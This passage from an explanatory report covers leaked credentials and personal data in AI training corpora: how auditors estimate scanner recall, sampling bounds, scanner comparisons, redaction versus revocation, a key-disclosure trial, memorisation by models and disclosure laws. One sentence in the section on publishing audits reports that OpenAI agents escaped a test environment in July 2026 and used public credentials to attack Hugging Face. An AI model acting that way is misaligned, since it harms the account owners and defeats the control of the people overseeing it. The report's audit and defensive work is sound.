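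Suppose a corpus contains 500 keys with a distinctive prefix and 500 passwords, and two scanners each find 90% of the keys and 10% of the passwords. Each scanner finds 500 credentials, and about 410 of these are on both lists. The estimate is then 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610, although the corpus contains 1,000.

The error can be larger in practice. On Gorijala's set of 194 credentials, TruffleHog found 71 and SecretFinder, another pattern-based scanner, found 63, all of which TruffleHog had also found. The estimated total is therefore 71, which would mean that TruffleHog missed nothing, when it actually missed 123.

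Combining different methods helps but may not be enough. Claude found 166 of the 194, Gorijala's own scanner found 151, and they had 150 in common. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of 167 from these counts, which is 27 too low. The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the two methods have similar weaknesses. If they specialise in different types of credential, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

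### What a clean sample can rule out

An auditor who checks a random sample and finds no credentials can also set an upper limit on the share of documents in the corpus that contain one. If that share is p, the probability that n random documents contain no credentials is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n.

To rule out a rate of 10 or more affected documents per million, the auditor needs to check about 300,000 documents and find no credentials. The 9.7 billion web documents in Dolma 3 could still include up to 97,000 with a credential. If the check detects only half of the affected documents, the upper limit on the rate doubles to 20 per million.

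Ruling out higher rates takes far fewer documents. About 2,900 clean documents would show that a sample of extracted text had a lower rate of affected pages than the December 2024 crawl, and 29,000 would show that the rate was less than a tenth as high.

The 3/n rule assumes that the auditor draws each document independently from the whole corpus. If the auditor picks 1,000 websites and checks 300 pages on each, the pages on a site may share one template and therefore one key. In the worst case, the 300,000 pages count as only 1,000 observations, and the limit rises from 10 to 3,000 per million. The limit also doesn't cover documents that the auditor couldn't read, such as those in the datasets that failed in Ayrey's scan.

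A sample gives a poor estimate of the number of different credentials, because credentials with many copies are more likely to appear in it. A random 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages would almost certainly include the walkability key, but a key on a single page has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Multiplying the number of different credentials in the sample by 1,000 would therefore greatly overestimate the total.

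### Sampling by stratum

When leaks are rare and concentrated, an auditor can learn more by dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. Suppose a corpus has 10 million pages with code samples and 990 million without. Credentials appear on 1,000 of every million code pages and on one of every million other pages. A random sample of 100,000 pages would include, on average, about 1,000 code pages and only about one leak.

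If the auditor takes 50,000 pages from each group instead, the code sample should contain about 50 leaks. Scaling up gives 10,000 affected code pages, with an interval of roughly 7,000 to 13,000. The other sample will probably contain no leaks, but the upper bound for that group would still be 3/50,000 of 990 million, or 59,400 pages. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the other group, because it is so large.

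Sampling by stratum also helps when checking matches. A random sample of 100 from the 2 million matches in Demir and colleagues' data would include about 97 for GitHub, two for Cloudflare and probably none for the other 12 services, which had 92% of the live credentials. Sampling 100 matches per service would give a useful estimate for most services.

A sample of 100 matches would still be too small for GitHub. If none of the 100 were live, the upper limit on live matches would be 3% of 1.9 million, or 57,000, while the true number was 119. For a detector with so few live matches, the auditor has to test every match or use a stricter pattern.

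### Comparisons of scanners

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest independent comparison. It tests nine scanners on SecretBench's 818 repositories and measures recall in two ways. The stricter measure requires a scanner to report every place a credential appears, while the looser one requires it to find the credential at least once in the repository.

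| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, every place | Recall, once per repository |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| Commercial X (anonymous) | 86,607 | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | Not measured | 17% |
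| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | Not measured | 67% |

No scanner did well on both precision and recall, and the best choice depended on the type of credential. TruffleHog found 98% of database and server addresses at least once but only 17% of passwords, while Gitleaks found 41% of the addresses and 85% of the passwords.

Some causes of these errors would matter even more on web text. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although SecretBench has 1,337 real credentials in them. On a raw crawl, that setting could exclude most of the text. TruffleHog flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of a GitLab help page's URL, as a GitLab token.

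These results are also out of date, since Basak and colleagues tested TruffleHog 3.18.0. They turned on its entropy check, which probably accounts for many of its false alarms. They also counted any string missing from SecretBench as a false alarm, so finding a real credential that was not labeled there lowered a scanner's measured precision.

Newer comparisons report much better results, but mostly for the researchers' own scanners. *AssetHarvester* reports 92% precision and 90% recall for its own tool, compared with less than 50% and 41% for nine older ones. The recall reported for Betterleaks also comes from its developer, as AppSec Santa points out. Rahman and colleagues' best language model missed 2.5% of the real credentials that regular expressions had flagged. If the expressions had found 88% of all credentials, as Gitleaks did, the combined recall would be about 86%.

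For web code, Gorijala tested nine scanners on the set of 194 credentials. Gorijala's own scanner had 86% precision and 78% recall, while TruffleHog, the next best, had 90% precision and 37% recall. TruffleHog found none of the 91 credentials that were Azure gateway keys or encrypted settings, but it found 69% of the other 103. Its overall recall therefore reflects one organisation's software as much as the scanner itself.

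The two papers also disagree about the scanners' settings. *SecretSifter* gives the same numbers of finds and false alarms for the eight rival scanners as *Secrets That Survive Everything*, but describes them as results with default settings. *Secrets That Survive Everything* says that four of the scanners, including TruffleHog, had six extra rules. On a subset of 129 credentials, those rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to 50%, so its recall with default settings could be far below 37%.

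Nobody seems to have published a comparable labelled set for general web text. Gorijala's sets contain real credentials, so other teams cannot get them, and they cover JavaScript, which extractors mostly remove. The GitHub issues that Ahmed and colleagues labelled are closer to ordinary prose, but the set includes only strings that regular expressions had flagged.

An auditor could build a better test set by taking a stratified sample of crawled pages and finding the credentials in it with pattern-based scanners, a language model that reads whole pages, and human readers. The auditor could then replace each credential with a random string in the same format, so that other teams could test their scanners on the pages without receiving working credentials.

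## Redaction, revocation and the trained model

Suppose a developer finds Mara's tutorial in a corpus, with a live Windle key and her phone number in it. The developer can delete the whole page, replace the two strings with placeholders, or report the key so that Windle revokes it, and these responses protect different people.

| Response | Owner of the account | Person named in the text | Models trained on the new release |
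|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Still at risk from every other copy | Protected in this release only | Learn neither the string nor the rest of the page |
| Replace the string | Still at risk from every other copy | Partly protected in this release, because the surrounding text remains | Learn the page without the string |
| Revoke the credential | Protected everywhere | Not protected | May memorise a string that no longer works |

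A developer who wants to protect Mara's account and future models has to both redact the key and report it. Nobody can revoke her phone number, so the developer can only delete or replace it.

### Redaction in current pipelines

Code corpora have the most thorough redaction. Hugging Face ran StarPII, the detector BigCode built for its StarCoder models, over every file in the training edition of The Stack v3. It replaced most of what StarPII detected with placeholders, but it replaced IP addresses with invented private ones, so code that needs an address still has one. It also removed the saved outputs from notebooks (files that mix code with its results), since these may have included printed credentials. Hugging Face warns that detection is imperfect and that keys may remain.

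Web corpora get lighter treatment. FineWeb's dataset card describes replacing email addresses and public IP addresses but lists no step for credentials. Its developers left phone numbers in place because a pattern for them would have produced too many false positives. Subramani and colleagues note that the first version of Dolma used patterns from Elazar and colleagues to find email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. Dolma's developers replaced the matches on pages with five or fewer and deleted pages with more.

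For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues deleted whole PDFs of private types, such as bank statements. Its code, which comes from Stack-Edu, seems to have had less protection. Ayrey found 19,977 live credentials in two copies of Stack-Edu. Probably nobody had redacted those copies, though it's also possible that a detector missed many credentials. The Stack v2, from which Stack-Edu derives, lists files by ID and doesn't include their text. Hugging Face said that BigCode had removed personal data and keys from the files it trained on, but that the originals in the Software Heritage archive still contain them, so anyone who builds a dataset from those originals has to redact it again.

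### What false matches cost

False matches do more harm in a redaction pipeline than in an audit, because they damage the text instead of just wasting a reviewer's time. Subramani and colleagues ran their improved patterns over The Pile and estimated from hand-checked samples how many matches were real.

| Type | Matches | Estimated real cases | Harmless strings that redaction would overwrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
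| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 3.8 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 1.00 million |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 143,000 |

About a third of all replacements would be mistakes. One number mistaken for a phone number was 2147483647, the largest value that many programs can store in an ordinary integer, which starts with the Dallas area code. Replacing it with a placeholder would break a correct line of code.

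8.3 million mistakes are few in a corpus of 383 billion tokens, but they are concentrated in code, tables and version numbers. The estimates are also uncertain. Elazar and colleagues put the number of phone numbers in The Pile at 38 million, more than 100 times as many, using a pattern they judged 65% precise. Subramani and colleagues found that the same pattern had almost zero precision. A developer should check a sample of their own corpus before trusting either figure.

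The harm from a mistaken redaction also depends on the string. If a developer mistakes a commit hash for an old GitHub token and replaces it, the model is almost unaffected, because it can learn very little from a random string. Developers can therefore redact credentials broadly and accept low precision, but an auditor who wants to warn owners needs a short list with few errors.

Deleting a whole document over a mistaken flag loses more data than redacting the flagged text. Deleting every example that the trained model flagged for credentials in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* would have removed nearly a tenth of the dataset, most of it unnecessarily.

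### Older releases

Redacting a new release does not change earlier ones. According to The Turing Way, BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months, removing code whose owners had opted out and files flagged for personal data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* shows that version 1.1 was the first to exclude opted-out code, but anyone who had downloaded version 1.0 still had it. The terms of use require people who share a copy to pass on the same terms, but BigCode cannot delete files from other people's disks.

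The Stack v3 follows the same policy, with opt-outs applied before each patch release. Hugging Face makes users of the unredacted full edition responsible for redacting whatever they derive from it. People often copy data from one dataset to another without contacting the original publisher, so corrections rarely reach the copies.

A model trained on version 1.0 of a corpus doesn't change when a corrected version 1.1 appears. Retraining on the corrected text would help, but developers seldom retrain a large model to remove one string.

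### What revocation repairs

Revoking a credential makes every copy of it useless at once, including any that a model has memorised. It can't undo what happened while the credential worked. If a thief has already copied the identity records behind the leaked Indian database login, changing the password does not delete the thief's copy. Other information in the same file may also stay useful. The leaked CISA repository contained a detailed map of the agency's cloud systems, and, as *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* points out, anyone who saved a copy still has the map after the agency replaces every key.

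Some issuers restrict exposed keys instead of revoking them. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) detects an exposed key, it limits what the key can do, opens a support case and emails the account's security contact, but leaves the key working to avoid interrupting the owner's systems. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that an attacker can still do serious harm with a restricted key. Of the 768 keys with full control in Truffle Security's retest, 526 were root keys, which belong to the account itself rather than to one of its users.

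In Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), an interview that Truffle Security paid for, Ayrey said that OpenAI and Slack cancel exposed keys, while Amazon, Google and most other cloud companies usually don't. Demir and colleagues, however, say that Google and Microsoft disable leaked keys, notify the owners, or both. The Stack v3 contains 69,041 live Google service account keys, which suggests that neither measure has worked well, at least for old leaks.

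Automatic reporting seems to increase the chance that leaked credentials are revoked. GitLab passes leaked credentials to the companies that issued them, some of which revoke them automatically. GitHub has a similar programme, and Truffle Security found that Amazon keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. Key owners on GitHub may also differ in other ways, but nearly all the npm tokens in The Stack v3 had been revoked, which also suggests that reporting helps.

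### The "Keys on Doormats" disclosure trial

If the issuer does not act, somebody has to persuade the owner to. Demir and colleagues tried this with 2,435 organisations. Most owned the affected websites, and 156 were outside companies whose scripts had exposed a key. The team sent 9,746 emails, about four per organisation. Some went to the security contact listed in the site's security.txt file, and others to general addresses for security, abuse reports, the webmaster and the front office. Each email named the service, the page and the first few characters of the key, and recommended both removing and revoking it. The team sent a reminder a week later.

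Of these emails, 58% bounced, but 68.5% of the organisations received at least one. The researchers searched by hand for addresses for 68 banks, hospitals, government bodies and similar organisations that the emails had not reached, and found 61. They then checked the websites and the keys daily for two weeks, and once more after almost six months.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
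| Credentials still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 (50%) | 1,019 (73%) |
| Credentials the services still accepted | 1,175 | 865 (74%) | 660 (56%) |

The emails clearly sped up removal. Without them, only about 10% of exposed credentials disappeared from websites in the first month. But the trial had no control group, so it is harder to say how many revocations the emails caused.

Owners removed keys about twice as often as they revoked them. If both rows count the same credentials, at least 159 keys were gone from the website on day 14 but still worked. These are the most troublesome cases for a corpus audit, because the owner believes the problem is solved but every earlier crawl still holds a working key.

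By day 172, the number of visible credentials had gone back up, though fewer of them worked. The team thinks owners had accidentally republished some, for example when a later build put an old key back. The day-172 count comes from a single scan, so differences in what the crawler loaded that day could explain part of the rise.

Only 70 people replied personally. Of these, 39 had not known about the exposure and about 14 had. A supplier to one country's banking network never replied but did revoke a GitHub token that gave access to the software of the country's major banks. Moderately popular websites were the most likely to revoke their exposed credentials. The team suggests that the largest sites use one key in too many places to replace it easily, while the smallest lack the skill or staff.

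### Why owners leave keys active

About 44% of the keys in this trial had stopped working after six months, compared with 19% of the keys that Truffle Security found on GitLab and Bitbucket and reported to users and services. Active websites probably have more attentive owners than old repositories, and Demir's team reported only keys for 14 important services.

Truffle Security's study explains some of the failures. Many developers did nothing or overwrote the file, and some (2.3%) deleted the repository or made it private. Deleting or hiding the repository can make matters worse, because developers can no longer look up which key to revoke. In 5.9% of the repositories, someone removed a credential and then put it or another one back.

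Even developers who know they should cancel a key they leaked often lack permission to do so, and cancelling a key that a product depends on can take the product offline. Demir and colleagues suspect the same problem when one key serves several purposes. A company can avoid delays in cancelling keys by linking its scanner to the issuer. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, software detected and revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after the upload.

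### Notifying owners in bulk

Writing to owners one by one does not scale to a large corpus. If each of the 221,303 live credentials on Hugging Face had a different owner, contacting them as Demir and colleagues did would take about 885,000 emails, and more than half a million would bounce. Many records also have no equivalent of a website's contact page, and a key in a chat log may have no name attached.

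Ayrey therefore reported only the most dangerous findings individually and sent others to the issuing companies for bulk revocation. Truffle Security has since turned this into a standing programme. On its blog index, *The Dig*, the company says it tracks 1.4 million live credentials and is asking issuers to revoke them. The names shown include Hugging Face, Notion and Twilio. The company has not reported how many of these credentials the programme has revoked. The programme's success depends on whether companies like Amazon are willing to cancel keys that their customers may be using.

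According to Ayrey, Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on every upload to a public repository and emails the uploader when it finds a live credential. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, it also revokes its own tokens automatically.

These emails usually go to an uploader who can redact the dataset but can't revoke the key, because it belongs to someone else. Ayrey's team found 787 live Hugging Face tokens in the datasets and traced most of them. About 700 came from somebody else's corpus, and only 63 belonged to the account that had published them. Every Amazon, Google, Azure, Docker or database credential that the team could trace belonged to someone other than the publisher.

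### Whether publishing an audit helps attackers

Attackers can learn from an audit that a corpus is worth searching, which matters most for places they have neglected. Truffle Security's decoys suggest that automated programs already watch GitHub closely, so a report about GitHub gives attackers little new information. Nobody tried to use the decoy key left on Bitbucket, but a report that Bitbucket is full of working keys could lead attackers to search there.

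Public datasets are probably somewhere in between. The scanner is free, and Ayrey writes that the whole scan of Hugging Face cost less than a thief could spend in a month with one top-tier AI key. The highest limit he mentions is $200,000, which an organised group could afford. Automated attackers are also looking for credentials. eSecurity Planet's *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Found Leaking Credentials* reports that OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment in July 2026 found public credentials and used some to attack Hugging Face. Keeping an audit secret would not have stopped them, and it would have left owners and issuers with no reason to act.

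The usual compromise is to publish totals and withhold details that would help someone find a particular key. Ayrey left out file paths, key strings and the names of affected people and companies, and delayed the post until the most critical of them had confirmed the warning. He also writes that he withheld the names of the datasets, although the post names The Stack, Dolma 3, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Naming them was a reasonable exception, because people who train on these corpora need to know that they contain live keys, and knowing which corpus to search is little help in finding a particular key among billions of documents.

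### When a model remembers a string

Deleting a string from a corpus matters more if a model would otherwise memorise it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists factors that earlier studies found increase memorisation: repetition in the training text, rare or unique wording, a larger model and a longer prompt.

Repetition is the factor in recall that an auditor can measure. *Position* (2025) argues that the danger of models recalling pretraining text exactly is overrated, especially for text a model saw fewer than four times. Developers now train models on huge, varied corpora and mostly use each document only once or a few times, which reduces the effect of any one passage.

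By that standard, a model is unlikely to memorize most leaked keys, but it may memorize the walkability key and the Infura key, which each had more than 10,000 copies. Deduplication would not remove all of these copies, because it compares whole documents or long passages, and different pages can contain the same key. A key that appears only once in the source data can also exceed the limit after mixing, because some developers repeat the text they rate highest, as the Dolma 3 team did. An auditor who wants to protect the model should therefore count copies in the final mix and redact the most frequent strings first.

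The limit of four is only a rule of thumb for pretraining. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) examines fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Each email address occurred exactly once in the data, yet the models reproduced some of them.

Up to a third of the memorised addresses became retrievable only later, after the model had read other people's similar addresses. When the team removed text with overlapping names and repeated the training, the model memorised only 10 of 177 such addresses. Removing one person's data could also cause the model to reveal someone else's. Redaction on request may therefore protect the person who asks but slightly increase the risk to others. The effect is probably weaker for random keys, which share little except a prefix.

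### Personal data and credentials in model outputs

Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9b exactly reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses they tested and 14.2% of the IP addresses, but only 3.3% of the phone numbers without a country code. A version of the model with 160 million parameters, about a fortieth of the size, reproduced 2.3% of the email addresses.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. If a text mentions Mara Lind of Windle, anyone could guess that her address is mara.lind at Windle's domain. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of an item the preceding text gives away:

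overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared with the preceding text / length of the item.

Researchers tested models trained on mC4, a multilingual web corpus, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 0.90 for addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded items with high overlap, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

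This is a strong objection to studies that count every correct email address as a leak. It probably does not explain the whole gap between 1% and 20%, since the two teams used different models and corpora. The objection is weak for credentials, because a tutorial's text gives no clue to the characters of a random key, and the chance of guessing 32 random letters and digits is about 4 in 10^58. A model that produces a real key of that kind has either memorised it or copied it from the prompt.

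Two studies report that commercial models output credentials or personal data. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models and confirmed an average of 92.6 such items per model. They counted an item as confirmed if it also appeared in public code on GitHub and people who read the context judged it to be real. A name or street address could match by coincidence, unlike a long key. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recovered credentials from three commercial systems and warn that keys repeated across repositories are most at risk.

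Neither study gives the probability that a particular leaked key will appear in a model's output. For a thief, searching a public corpus is still far easier than prompting a model trained on it. Models matter more as a source of leaked keys when the corpus is closed or the original page has disappeared.

Repeating exact strings is also only part of the risk for personal data. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that a model's ability to recall a passage word for word doesn't reliably predict whether it will reveal the information when asked an ordinary question. A model could report that Mara had pneumonia without repeating a sentence of her post. The paper also notes that removing names, addresses and ID numbers before fine-tuning reduces leaks but does not always prevent them.

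### Closed corpora and legal duties

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data private, so only they can routinely scan it. Outsiders can test what a model produces, as Ge and colleagues did, or scan public sources that the companies probably used. Courts can sometimes give outsiders access to the data itself. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* had experts search training data on computers that OpenAI provided. They were looking for news articles, but the same arrangement would work for credentials.

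In the EU, data protection authorities can demand access to personal data and to the information they need for an investigation. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a developer used the data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. People can also ask a company to erase their data under the GDPR, although this right has exceptions and erasing one person's data from a trained model is technically difficult.

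Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers with models already on the market before then have until August 2027. The official template requires the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not a credential scan or a count of personal data.

The United States has no general federal law on the subject. California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must state whether the data include personal information and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. A yes or no is enough, so a developer who removed 99% of the phone numbers and one who removed none could both answer yes to the first question. Californians can also ask a business to delete information it collected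 from them, but that right probably doesn't cover most scraped text, because the business collected it from someone else's website.

None of these disclosure rules requires developers to look for leaked keys or tell the owners about them, but the rules do make outside audits somewhat easier. If a company names a public dataset in its summary, an auditor can scan that dataset, though the summary won't show which documents remained after the company's filtering or how often they were used in training.
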